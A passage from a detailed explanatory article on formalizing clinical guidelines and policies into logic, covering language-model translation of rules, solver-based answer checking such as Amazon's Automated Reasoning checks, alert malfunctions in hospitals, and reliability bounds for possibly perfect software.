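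The name of the index is also ambiguous. The published list of codes includes one for the measure described above and two labeled "oxygenation index". In English-language medicine, that name often refers to a different number, which also depends on the pressure in the ventilator and rises as the lungs get worse. If a hospital used this number in the rule, almost every ventilated patient would score below 100, so people with fairly healthy lungs would count as severe cases. The rule also does not count an index of exactly 100 as severe, although the widely used Berlin definition of ARDS does.

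### What the clinicians corrected

The German indicators needed this precision because hospitals were already measuring them with software, based on slightly different interpretations. A hospital could rise in a ranking by choosing an easier interpretation. Von Dincklage and colleagues formalized 22 of the 31 measures in the ten indicators. They left out the other nine, which cover matters such as staffing that hospitals can check by hand.

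Few people know both intensive care and data formats well enough to spot errors in the translation. The team therefore wrote each measure in an intermediate language that both groups could read. Its sentences contain only medical concepts, the words AND, OR and NOT, and numerical conditions such as "≤5". Nine clinicians from six university hospitals, including the indicators' main authors, reviewed these sentences together with four data specialists. The first version contained "a high number of errors" in both the logic and the medical concepts. The reviewers sent corrections back until they had no more to make.

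Technical staff then coded 52 of the 58 concepts using two international vocabularies, LOINC for laboratory tests and device readings and SNOMED CT for everything else. The team had to create its own codes for the other six, including tidal volume per kilogram of ideal weight. A hospital that wants to use the breathing limit must therefore connect that code to its own ventilator data, and can introduce new mistakes when it does.

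For the final check, a data specialist who had not seen the original indicators translated the coded version back into the intermediate language. The clinicians compared the result with what they had meant, and after further corrections the German intensive care association adopted the rules as its official digital version. The people responsible for the requirements took part throughout, which is strong evidence that the rules are faithful to them. But the reviewers used no checklist and did not measure how often they agreed, and nobody had yet run the rules on patient data.

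A detail can easily change in translation, and the published tables still contain an example. The first table applies one nutrition measure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or less, while the back-translation excludes patients at 30 or more, so only the first table includes a patient at exactly 30. The back-translation fits the usual definition of obesity, so the change may have been deliberate.

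Another measure counts patients as free of pain if they score 3 or less on any one of three scales. Taken literally, this definition includes a patient who rates their pain at 8 out of 10 but scores 3 on a scale based on facial expression and movement. The clinicians presumably meant the score on whichever scale suits the patient.

The difference between a clock hour and any sixty minutes also matters here, over eight-hour periods. Staff must assess sedation, pain and delirium every eight hours, which the rules define as once in each of three fixed shifts. The morning shift starts at 6:00 and the afternoon shift ends at 22:00, so a nurse could satisfy the rule for both shifts by assessing a patient at 6:00 and again at 21:59, almost 16 hours later.

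### Language models as translators

The German project took repeated meetings of senior clinicians, so there is a strong incentive to automate part of the work. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, had Claude Opus 4.5 translate the guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). The target language was answer set programming, in which a rule looks like this:

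offer("pancreatic protocol CT") :- have("obstructive jaundice")

The part after ":-" is the condition, so under this rule any patient with obstructive jaundice is offered a particular kind of scan. The model first listed the medical terms in the guideline, then defined relations such as "have" and "offer", and then wrote the rules. People can inspect the output of each step. The prompts contained six worked examples, all from the pancreatic cancer guideline.

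This produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original and judged it correct, incorrect, missing key information or containing invented content. They also noted recommendations that had produced no rule. Most of the translations were correct, although the results for lung cancer were worse. Even with the two texts side by side, the clinicians sometimes disagreed about whether a rule was faithful. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.716 for both guidelines, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

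| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing detail | A rule omits the word "urgent", or calls for surveillance without saying for which disease |
| Lost order | A scan should come before doctors drain the bile duct, but the rule does not treat the drainage as a separate step |
| Added detail | An ordinary CT scan becomes a "pancreatic protocol CT" |
| No rule | Cancer services should have rapid access to a certain type of scan, which is not a decision about a patient |

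Missing details were the most common problem, and invented details were rare. The reviewers' category for missing information was meant for incomplete rules that were "still clinically effective". That description may not fit a rule that drops "urgent" from a cancer referral.

On the lung cancer guideline, the three-step method was no more accurate than asking for the rules in one step, but it left fewer recommendations untranslated. Gupta and colleagues consider this an advantage because a reviewer can correct a faulty rule more easily than add a missing one. That holds only if someone reviews every rule, since an uncorrected faulty rule gives doctors wrong advice, while a missing one leaves them to decide as they did before.

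The team then ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 patient descriptions written by cancer doctors. On average, 89% of the software's recommendations were right, but it made only 77% of the recommendations it should have. Most of these errors came from the language model's summaries of the patients rather than from the rules. The 20 patients triggered only about 64% of the rules, so this test did not check the other 36% or so.

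Gupta and colleagues also warn about missing data. Answer set programming treats any fact absent from the program as false. A rule that offers a drug to patients without kidney disease would therefore also offer it when nobody has recorded whether the patient has the disease. A safer rule would distinguish "no" from "unknown", and a clinician would have to decide what to do about "unknown". Gupta and colleagues do not consider the system ready for direct use in clinics.

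*CodeClinic* (Ossowski, Liu and colleagues, 2026) translates guidelines into ordinary Python code instead. Its pipeline gives a language model a guideline and access to the intensive care records of a Boston hospital, and prompts it to write a function that computes one medical concept, such as a score for organ failure. A second agent tests the function on about 100 labeled cases. If at least 90% of the answers are right, the function goes into a library. Otherwise the model receives the errors and tries again.

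Ossowski and colleagues call these functions "verified", meaning that they were tested this way, not proved correct. If a function gets 90 out of 100 cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%. Even that range is optimistic, because the model revised its code after seeing its errors on the same cases. A rare condition may not appear among 100 patients.

The labels matter as much as the guideline. They come from existing database code for the Boston hospital's records, and the guidelines are summaries that a language model wrote from medical papers. When the two disagree, the feedback pushes the function toward the labels. This helps a hospital that wants to use its local definitions, but a mistake in the labels can also end up in the code while the test score improves.

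With the library, a small language model answered 45.3% of new questions about patients correctly, compared with 38.1% without it. For concepts that depend on several others, such as sepsis, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 34.1%. These figures combine errors in the functions with errors in how the small model used them, so they don't measure how often the translations were faithful. The functions always give the same result for the same patient.

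### What proof has found in guidelines

Protocure, a research project funded by the European Union, aimed to improve guidelines by proving properties of them. *Improving medical protocols by formal methods* (ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues, 2006) describes the project's work on two guidelines published in peer-reviewed journals, an American one for jaundice in newborns and a Dutch one for type 2 diabetes. The researchers first modeled both in Asbru and looked for anything that prevented a satisfactory interpretation.

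| Problem in the text | Jaundice | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 1 | 4 |
| Incomplete | 10 | 38 |
| Inconsistent | 6 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0 | 2 |

The jaundice guideline, for example, listed a "rapid" rise in bilirubin as a warning sign without defining "rapid". (Bilirubin is the yellow substance that causes jaundice, and high levels can damage a baby's brain.) The guideline was only for healthy newborns and stated that babies with jaundice in their first 24 hours don't count as healthy, but it also gave instructions for those babies.

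The researchers found these 61 problems while writing the formal version, before they had proved anything. Three medical experts then judged how serious some of them were. They considered most of the jaundice problems minor, although one expert thought some were serious because they showed a lack of care. They considered about half of the diabetes problems very serious, and one extremely serious. A hospital could therefore get much of the benefit by formalizing a guideline, even without proving anything about it.

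The researchers then translated the jaundice model into the language of KIV, a proof assistant. One goal of intensive phototherapy, which treats jaundice with light, is to lower bilirubin by at least 1 mg/dL within four to six hours. Using KIV, they proved in more than a thousand steps that the model meets this goal. But the proof would succeed even if the light had no effect on any baby, because the model stops the treatment if bilirubin doesn't fall enough, so any treatment that continues meets the goal.

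Ten Teije and colleagues learned more from their second proof attempt, which tested whether treatment under the guideline always meets another medical body's quality indicator for jaundice. The indicator allows no more than one bilirubin test after phototherapy ends. They found a counterexample. If doctors observe the baby for more than 24 hours after phototherapy, the guideline's schedule can lead to two tests, so a hospital that adopted both documents would sometimes have to break one of them.

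The proof succeeded once the researchers added three assumptions:

1. Bilirubin is normal when phototherapy ends.
2. Observation lasts less than 24 hours.
3. Bilirubin is still normal after the observation.

Medical experts confirmed that these assumptions describe most newborns. The list is useful in itself, because doctors can use it to see when the two documents may conflict. Reporting only that the guideline "provably satisfies" the indicator would be a mistake, since the assumptions leave out the babies with more persistent jaundice.

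This work took more than a person-year and required experts in medicine, modeling and proof. Bäumler, Balser and colleagues (2006), in *Verification of medical guidelines by model checking*, automated much of the later work on the jaundice guideline. Their software turned the Asbru model into input for a model checker, which examined about 400 properties in three and a half hours. About 40 of these concerned medical goals, and the other 360 or so were basic checks, such as whether each treatment can start and always ends, and whether each condition can ever make a difference.

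To make this feasible, Bäumler and colleagues left out the passage of time and let the patient's measurements change arbitrarily. This can cause false alarms, so a person has to examine each counterexample. They found this effort acceptable.

The basic checks exposed several errors in the Asbru model, and the medical checks revealed cases that its writers had forgotten. In one case, bilirubin did not fall during intensive phototherapy but the treatment continued, because the condition for stopping it was too weak. Ten Teije and colleagues had proved that this could not happen. The two models express the stopping condition differently, so both results can be right. But a doctor told only that researchers had verified the jaundice guideline could not know which version they meant.

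Both teams started from what a particular guideline should achieve. *Checking the Quality of Clinical Guidelines using Automated Reasoning Tools* (2008) instead explores using automated deduction to check guidelines against general requirements. One might be that a guideline never recommends two drugs where one would be enough. Such a requirement needs translating only once for many guidelines, although each guideline still needs a formal version.

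### How a correct rule becomes wrong

A rule that matches its guideline when a hospital installs it can fail later, even if nobody edits it. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes failures of this kind at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to check the thyroid function of patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. It stopped working when the drug's internal code changed in another system, because the alert still checked for the old code.

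According to the consultancy ThinkReliability, the failure began in 2009, and the hospital noticed and fixed it in February 2013. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* reports that it came to light by chance while the study's lead author was demonstrating the system. Wright and colleagues also surveyed the doctors in charge of information systems at other organizations. Of these, 93% had seen at least one such malfunction, and two-thirds had them every year, Miliard reports in *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says*.

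Six years later, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, collected nine cases in which software handled the way patients take a drug wrongly. One hospital had an alert for smokers who were not receiving any drug to help them quit. If S is the hospital's list of such drugs, the rule is:

alert(p) ⇔ smokes(p) and p takes no drug in S

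The list was defined by ingredient and included varenicline, which at the time came only as a tablet. In 2021, US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the drug database, the software automatically added it to S. Smokers who used the spray for their eyes no longer triggered the alert. A proof that the program follows the formula would have been valid before and after the change, because adding a drug to S did not alter the formula.

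Similar mistakes affected many kinds of drugs:

| Drugs the software looked for | Product it also included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-blockers for heart patients | Timolol eye drops for glaucoma | No reminder to prescribe a beta-blocker |
| Cyclosporine for transplant patients | Cyclosporine eye drops | A needless reminder to measure drug levels in the blood |
| Steroids that weaken the immune system | Steroid injections into a joint | Patients wrongly counted as high priority for a COVID-19 vaccine |
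| Drugs for high blood pressure | Minoxidil for hair loss | The wrong patients identified for a clinical trial |

Needless alerts are easier to discover than missing ones, because they annoy people. Doctors who overrode the cyclosporine reminder left comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" Nobody complains about a missing alert, and one of the researchers discovered the varenicline problem only after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the nasal spray.

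A blanket rule about routes would not solve the problem. Another hospital had set its software to ignore duplicate prescriptions if the patient took the two drugs by different routes. That is sensible for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet, but it also suppressed the warning when a patient received one blood thinner by mouth and another by injection, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding. Wright and colleagues recommend deciding separately for each drug whether to ignore duplicates given by different routes.

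They also suggest limiting each list to the right forms of a drug from the start, even if only one form exists. Searching existing lists for drugs that appear in both a form that acts on the whole body and one that acts locally finds many errors. Drug databases can change every day, so the software should notify staff when a familiar drug becomes available in a new form.

Changes beyond codes and drug lists can also make alerts malfunction. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found the same patterns across organizations, including faults after software upgrades and after moving rules from one computing environment to another. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* adds changes in medical recommendations, hospital policy and the way staff work. A hospital therefore needs to record which edition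 of a guideline each rule came from, and to repeat the translation and any proof when a new edition appears.

Counting alerts can reveal a complete failure. If an alert appears at random, three times a week on average, there is about a 5% chance of a week without one while the alert still works. For an alert that appears once a month, equally strong evidence takes three months without one. Counting works less well for the nasal spray, which suppressed the alert for only a few patients.

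Staff could test the alert more directly by creating an artificial patient who has taken amiodarone for 13 months without a thyroid test, and checking every night that the alert appears. Each night they would need to enter a new prescription through the live ordering system, backdated 13 months. A record saved before the code changed would still contain the old code, so the alert would keep appearing for the artificial patient after it had stopped for real ones.

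## Translating each question at the moment of decision

A hospital can spend months reviewing a fixed rule and then test it every night, but a chatbot that answers questions about a policy gets a new question each time. A language model has to translate the question and the answer into logic within seconds, usually with nobody to review the translation, before a solver checks the answer against stored rules.

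The solver's verdict always follows from the formulas it receives, but a language model writes those formulas and translates the question correctly only some of the time. The answer therefore has only some probability of being correct, even when the service reports a proof.

### How Amazon's service works

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, for chatbots that answer questions about matters such as refunds, loans and employee benefits. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works.

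A language model formalizes the company's policy in advance by splitting the document into passages, defining variables for each one and writing the rules as formulas. Software then merges variables with similar descriptions. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, which would take a long time to review. To help with the review, the service can display each rule in simple English and use a solver to generate test cases.

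When someone asks a question, three language models independently translate the question and the chatbot's answer. Each produces premises, which are the facts of the case, and a conclusion, which is the claim to check. An and colleagues give the example of a park with these prices:

- Admission costs $50, or $37.50 in the low season.
- Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half the price with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar, but the discount is then at most 25%.
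- A 10% tax applies to what the visitor spends.

A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough in the low season, and the chatbot incorrectly answers no. Without credits, the price is $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, which is over the budget. Using credits shrinks the discount and raises the price to $38.13 before tax, but the senior can cover $15 of that with credits that cost $9 and pay the other $23.13 in cash. The total is then $32.13, or $35.34 with tax, which is within the budget. Two older Claude models judged the chatbot's answer correct, while the solver found the exception.

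The service also uses the solver to compare the three translations. For a translation with premises P and conclusion C, it counts how many of the three are consistent with P and imply "if P then C". Consistency is required because a translation that rules out P would imply "if P then C" whatever C says. If two models translate the answer as "cannot enter" and the third as "can enter", the "cannot enter" translations each score 2/3 and the "can enter" translation scores 1/3. By default, the service accepts a translation only if it scores 3/3.

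It then returns one of seven verdicts. In the table, M is the formal policy, and the examples apply the park's rule that visitors over 65 count as seniors.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long | A question with hundreds of ticket prices |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | "I'm nearly 66. Do I get the discount?" |
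| No translations | The policy has no variables for the text | "Will my grandchildren enjoy the park?" |
| Impossible | P contradicts M | "I'm 70 but not a senior." |
| Invalid | M and P rule out C | "I'm 70." "Then you don't qualify as a senior." |
| Valid | M and P together imply C | "I'm 70." "Then you qualify as a senior." |
| Satisfiable | C could be true or false | "I'm a senior." "Then admission is $37.50 before discounts." |

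The service tests for "impossible" before "valid". This order avoids the flaw in VERIMED's answer check, which would accept any answer about a situation that the rules exclude.

A "valid" verdict covers only the text the models managed to translate. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the claim may come back as valid. The service will probably list "fake doctor's note" as an untranslated premise, but someone has to read that list. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service only returns its findings and doesn't block anything itself, so the company has to program the chatbot to act on them.

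### What 99% soundness means

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 policy documents, using formal policies that nobody had reviewed. The answers were valid in 377 pairs. Most of the other 186 answers were altered versions of valid ones, for example with a necessary condition removed. They ran each pair three times, which gave 1,689 decisions.

The service certified 10 wrong answers. An and colleagues define soundness as:

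1 − (wrong answers certified / all decisions)

This gives 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. The table scales the results up to 100,000 decisions with the same mix of answers.

| | Valid answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 10,006 | 592 |
| Not certified | 56,957 | 32,445 |

The service would certify 592 wrong answers and leave about 85% of the valid answers uncertified. Of the answers it certified, 5.6% would be wrong, which a customer might not expect from a service with 99.4% soundness. The figure of 592 is also a rough estimate. Even if all 1,689 decisions were independent, 10 errors would be compatible with a true rate of about 280 to 1,090 per 100,000. Three runs of the same case are not independent, so the real range is wider.

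Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If 99% of its answers are right, a checker that approves everything has 99% soundness, and one that approves nothing has 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can score higher by refusing to certify, so they also report the share of valid answers it certifies. They chose soundness because their customers wanted to know how likely a given request is to receive a wrong approval.

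For comparison, they asked language models to judge the same answers without a solver:

| Method | Soundness | Valid answers certified | Wrong answers among those certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, three translations that agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| Solver, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judgments that agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, one judgment | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |

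With a single translation, the solver did about as well as three language-model judgments. Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but mostly because the service certified fewer answers. If it had discarded the same number of certificates at random, about 14 wrong approvals would have remained. The 5.6% and 7.3% are also too close to distinguish with so few errors. Another advantage of the solver is that it can list the rules behind each verdict for an auditor to check.

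Reviewing the formal policy helps more. An and colleagues compared two formal versions of Ryanair's refund policy on 62 test cases. The unreviewed version led to two wrong approvals and certified 25% of the valid answers. The other version, which people had reviewed for several hours, led to no wrong approvals and certified 45.5% of the valid answers. The reviewers had used some of the tests while revising the policy, and only 18 of the 62 answers were wrong, so the result doesn't show that the error rate is close to zero.

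The reviewers also found questions that the airline would have to settle. Passengers may be able to get a refund for a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes those who took the delayed flight. Under another passage, passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, but a later passage makes exceptions. The language model had translated the no-refund rule without the exceptions, so the case of a passenger whom the airline had refused to let board became "impossible".

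A chatbot can also use the service's feedback to revise a rejected answer. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers certified rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Revision makes the service more useful, but each new attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. In a separate experiment that allowed up to ten revisions, 14 questions could not be answered from the source documents, yet the service eventually certified an answer to one of them.

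### An invented case: the old blood test

In this invented case, a hospital's policy bars a drug for patients whose kidney function is below 30 and permits it for everyone else. A doctor asks a chatbot whether a patient can have the drug. The patient's record holds a value of 32 from six months ago and a recent note that kidney function is worsening. The chatbot answers that the drug is permitted.

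Suppose the formal policy has one variable for kidney function, k, and two rules:

- k < 30 ⇒ not permitted
- k ≥ 30 ⇒ permitted

The language models translate the record as k = 32 and the answer as "permitted". The solver then searches for a case in which both rules hold, k = 32, and the drug is not permitted. The second rule excludes every such case, so the solver returns "unsat" and the verdict is "valid". The policy has no variable for a trend, so the note can appear only as an untranslated premise. The three translations would probably agree, because all must use the same variables.

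The logic is correct, but k should be the patient's kidney function today, and 32 is the value from six months ago. If it has since fallen by more than 2 points, the policy bars the drug. A better formal policy uses a separate variable, m, for the last measurement and states when it can stand in for the current value:

(m is less than three months old and no note reports worsening) ⇒ k = m

Three months is only an example, and a clinician would have to choose the actual time limit. This patient's measurement fails both conditions, so k is unknown. The solver can now find a case where the drug is permitted (k = 35) and another where it is barred (k = 28). The verdict changes to "satisfiable", and the chatbot should ask for a new blood test.

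| Treatment of the record | What follows about k | Verdict on "permitted" |
|---|---|---|
| Use the last value, whatever its age | k = 32 | Valid |
| Treat an old value as unknown | Nothing | Satisfiable |
| Also take "worsening" to mean that k is below the last value | k < 32 | Satisfiable |
| Use a new test result of 27 | k = 27 | Invalid |

The note doesn't settle this case, but it would if the last value were 30, because k would then have to be below 30.

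A patient who has never had a blood test should also get the verdict "satisfiable". Treating the missing value as unknown avoids the error Gupta and colleagues warned about, but it leads to more blood tests and delays some treatment.

### Radiology reports that agree with themselves

The formulas can also be wrong because someone misread the patient's condition. A radiology report has a findings section, which describes what is visible in the image, and an impression, which gives the diagnoses. In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the impression follows from the findings in reports that seven AI models wrote on chest X-rays from five collections.

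Another language model turned each findings section into a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the sharp angle at the bottom of the lung looks blunted. GPT-5.2 drafted rules connecting findings to diagnoses, and clinicians corrected them. One such rule might be that a blunted angle means fluid around the lung. A solver then checked whether each diagnosis in the impression followed from the findings and the rules. It also looked for diagnoses that the findings implied but the impression omitted.

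| Model | Stated diagnoses that follow from the findings | Implied diagnoses that the report states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4% | 42.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.5% | 71.1% |
| Llava-Vicuna-7B | 47.5% | 20.0% |

Singh and colleagues emphasize a different figure, soundness, which is about 96% even for Llava-Vicuna-7B. They define soundness as the share of stated diagnoses that the findings support, but their numbers match An and colleagues' definition, which counts every diagnosis that a report rightly leaves out as a success. A model can therefore score 96% even when more than half of its stated diagnoses don't follow from its findings.

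The check does not test whether the findings match the image. Two of the collections label each patient's conditions. When Singh and colleagues removed every diagnosis that the findings did not support, the share of diagnoses that matched the labels rose for every model, by 0.2 to 17.8 percentage points. But the share of labeled conditions that the reports named fell by 1.0 to 9.2 points.

The published figures also imply that only about 26% to 43% of the remaining diagnoses on the CheXpert collection matched the labels, depending on the model. For MedGemma-27B, the share was about 30% both before and after the check. The labels may contain errors, but most of the diagnoses that provably followed from the findings still seem to have been wrong for the patient.

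Singh and colleagues say that their guarantee assumes accurate findings, which a radiologist has to confirm. It also assumes a correct translation. Experts checked 100 translations and found no errors, which supports an error rate below about 3%. The translation treats any finding not mentioned in the report as absent, as is conventional in reporting. If a model misses a collapsed lung, the formula therefore encodes its signs as absent, and the solver cannot detect the mistake.

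### A reasoner that can leave facts unknown

*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes *VerClin*, a medical question-answering system that distinguishes missing facts from false ones. A language model turns each guideline into triggers, which make it relevant, and exclusions, which rule it out. The model also turns the patient's conversation into a list of facts. A program with fixed rules then gives each condition one of four values: entailed, contradicted, both (when the evidence conflicts) or unknown.

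*VerClin* gives the invented example of a man with chest tightness, a normal first heart test, a sore calf and a recent 13-hour flight. The normal heart test makes a heart attack less likely, but it doesn't contradict the signs of a blood clot in the lungs. *VerClin* would keep the guideline on clots and list it early because the risk is high. Language models acting as specialists then judge which guidelines apply, and GPT-5.2 writes the answer.

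Fan and colleagues compared it with GPT-5.2 alone and with GPT-5.2 given the five most relevant guideline texts:

| Test | GPT-5.2, high reasoning | GPT-5.2 with five texts | VerClin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 40.35 | 45.71 | 50.44 |
| HealthBench Professional | 46.92 | 69.89 | 74.38 |
| LLMEval-Med, reasoning and safety questions | 85.31 | 90.52 | 90.52 |

These scores probably overstate how well the system would do in a hospital. The guidelines came from the benchmarks' material, and Fan and colleagues corrected the system using its failures on the same benchmarks. They describe the results as fitted performance, not evidence that it would do as well on new kinds of question. They also ran each system only once.

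Much of the benefit depends on judgments by language models. When a condition is unknown and could affect the result, a language model looks at the evidence and may assign the condition another value. Without this step, the score on HealthBench Professional fell by 8.65 points.

*VerClin* also handles unknown exclusions in a way that suits warnings better than prescriptions. If a trigger is entailed and an exclusion is unknown, the guideline remains active. This is sensible for a possible blood clot, where the patient needs more tests. But if a guideline recommended the drug in the invented kidney case, the formal step would not stop the recommendation when the kidney value was unknown, though the specialist models might catch the problem. For a drug that can cause serious harm, a hospital should require proof that no exclusion applies.

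Nothing checks the final answer against the guidelines, so GPT-5.2 can still omit or distort them. Fan and colleagues also did not evaluate errors in the formal guidelines. If a patient forgets to mention a long flight or misstates the dose of a medicine, the reasoner works from incomplete or incorrect facts.

### Assumptions that people leave unstated

People routinely fill gaps in a text with assumptions, while a solver uses only what the formulas contain. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied this difference in confidentiality agreements. They took 400 examples from a dataset in which people had marked whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither, and relabeled them by strict logic. This changed 71 labels from "supported" to "neither" and 18 from "contradicted" to "neither".

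In one example, a contract allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. This rules out purposes not stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. A lawyer might assume that it does, but a solver can find a case where the parties agreed on the purpose by phone.

The solver's result is correct, because the conclusion doesn't follow from the clause alone. But a service that rejected every such conclusion would be of little use to a lawyer. The opposite error is to let a language model add whatever assumptions would make the conclusion follow. When Wang and colleagues asked models to state the assumptions behind a contract, some translations included obligations and permissions that were not in the text. Even people found it hard to judge what a contract supports. Two annotators agreed on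 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether the contract supported a statement or left it open.

Wang and colleagues propose that the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the question, and that a lawyer decide whether to accept them. In the example, the only assumption would be that the agreement states the purpose. In the kidney case, the same method could show a doctor that "permitted" depends on today's value being at least 30, and the doctor could then decide whether to order a test.

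The study also compared running the solver with asking a language model to work out what the solver would return. Running the solver gave clearly lower accuracy for four of the five language models, partly because many of the formulas they wrote didn't run or left out necessary assumptions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reported accuracy was 74.5% with the solver and 83.0% without it. But the study's breakdown of Claude's errors with the solver adds up to only 12%, which would put the solver ahead, so that comparison is unreliable.

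The language models often reported that a conclusion followed, or was contradicted, when the solver showed neither, at rates of 15.3% to 52.5% depending on the model. A buyer should therefore check that a solver ran. In finance, *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) used Automated Reasoning checks to write formal accounting rules, but put the rules into a language model's prompt as guidance. The rules raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. Although the system's full name includes the word "verified", no solver checks its answers.

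### Declining to answer

A system that can't establish an answer can abstain, or decline to give one. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) abstains when it can't confirm that a language model's translation of a sentence into logic is faithful. To check the translation, it uses a large handwritten grammar of English, rather than a language model, to derive the sentence's possible logical meanings. A solver then compares each meaning with the language model's formula.

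| Verdict | When it occurs |
|---|---|
| Certified | The formula is equivalent to one of the possible meanings |
| Not derivable | The search finished, and the formula matches none of the meanings it could express in logic |
| Abstain | The search or the solver ran out of time, or the grammar could not handle the sentence |
| Invalid candidate | The formula is malformed |

Keeping "not derivable" separate from "abstain" is useful because they call for different responses. A language model can try to repair a formula that doesn't match, but another attempt won't help if the grammar can't handle the sentence. A round-trip check has no independent source like the grammar, because a language model translates in both directions.

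Clark and Katz tested the method on three sets of logic questions. In the strict version, the system answered a question only if it had certified every sentence involved.

| Set of questions | Answered | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 25.5% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 56.7% | 100% |
| RuleTaker | 70.2% | 100% |

Without certification, the system answered about 90% of the ProofWriter questions, but about 15% of its answers were wrong. Certification reduces coverage so sharply because one uncertified sentence stops the system from answering the question. If each sentence has a 90% chance of certification, independently of the others, a question that depends on ten sentences has a 35% chance of being answered.

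The perfect accuracy was achieved on simple, artificial sentences, and *FOL-Proof* handles only a limited part of English. It can also certify a meaning that the grammar allows but no one intended. For example, it accepted formulas that translated "some A is not P" as "it is not the case that some A is P", which means that no A is P. A formula for the policy "some patients are not eligible" could therefore exclude every patient. A grammar also would not show whether "any hour" means a clock hour or any sixty minutes, because the sentence has the same structure either way.

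How often a system should abstain depends on what happens to the questions it leaves unanswered. In the Amazon benchmark, requiring three translations to agree instead of using one removed 17 wrong approvals and left 165 more answers uncertified. If staff review every uncertified answer, the stricter setting requires about ten extra reviews for each wrong approval it prevents. At $20 a review, the stricter setting is worth using if a wrong approval costs more than about $200. Wrongly approving a drug that can damage the kidneys would easily cost more than that, but wrongly approving a park ticket might not.

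## Estimating the risk that remains after a proof

To decide whether a checker is strict enough, an assessor has to estimate the risk that remains when it is used. Safety targets are usually probabilities, such as no more than one dangerous dose in 10,000 prescriptions. To count a proof toward such a target, the assessor has to convert it into a probability. The conversion must account for whatever the proof doesn't cover, including the possibility that the formula doesn't express what the doctors meant.

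### Software that may be perfect

In 2000 the software reliability researcher Bev Littlewood suggested a way to make this conversion. For a simple, very thoroughly checked program, an assessor can estimate how likely it is to have no faults, instead of how often it fails. Such a program is "possibly perfect", and the chance that it has a fault is its probability of non-perfection (pnp).

Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, uses this idea to explain an oddity in DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time. Software whose failure could destroy an aircraft had to meet 66 objectives, one more than software a level below. The extra objective was a stricter kind of test coverage. Yet regulators associated the higher level with one failure in a billion hours and the lower one with roughly one in 10 million. Test coverage doesn't measure a failure rate, so it is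 hard to see how stricter coverage could justify a hundredfold difference. It makes more sense as evidence that the software has no faults.

Rushby defines software as perfect if it will never fail, no matter how much people use it. Correctness is a weaker property, because it means only that the software meets its written requirements. If doctors want a dose limit for any sixty minutes and a pump enforces one for each clock hour, the pump's software may be correct but not perfect. Software can therefore be imperfect because of an error in its requirements. The later definition in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) counts only critical failures, so a pump with a misspelled message on its screen could still be perfect.

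A program either contains a critical fault or doesn't, so it may be unclear what the probability of a fault means. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that similar teams might have written for the same task with the same methods. The pnp is the share of those programs that contain a critical fault.

For a program working alone, the conversion is simple:

pfd = pnp × (chance of failure on one use, if the program is imperfect) ≤ pnp

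A pnp of 0.05 guarantees only that the pfd is at most 5%, which is far too high for a pump. But it also means the program has a 95% chance of never failing. The pnp is more useful when a simple program guards a complicated one.

### A bound for two channels

Littlewood became interested in such pairs in the early 1990s, while helping to assess the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The station has two systems, or channels, that can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. Its target was a pfd of no more than 1 in 1,000. The backup is much simpler and doesn't depend on software.

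Call the complicated channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the pfd of A and p_B the pnp of B. If the system stays safe whenever either channel works, there are four possible situations on any one use:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A works | Safe | Safe |
| A fails | Safe | Possibly unsafe |

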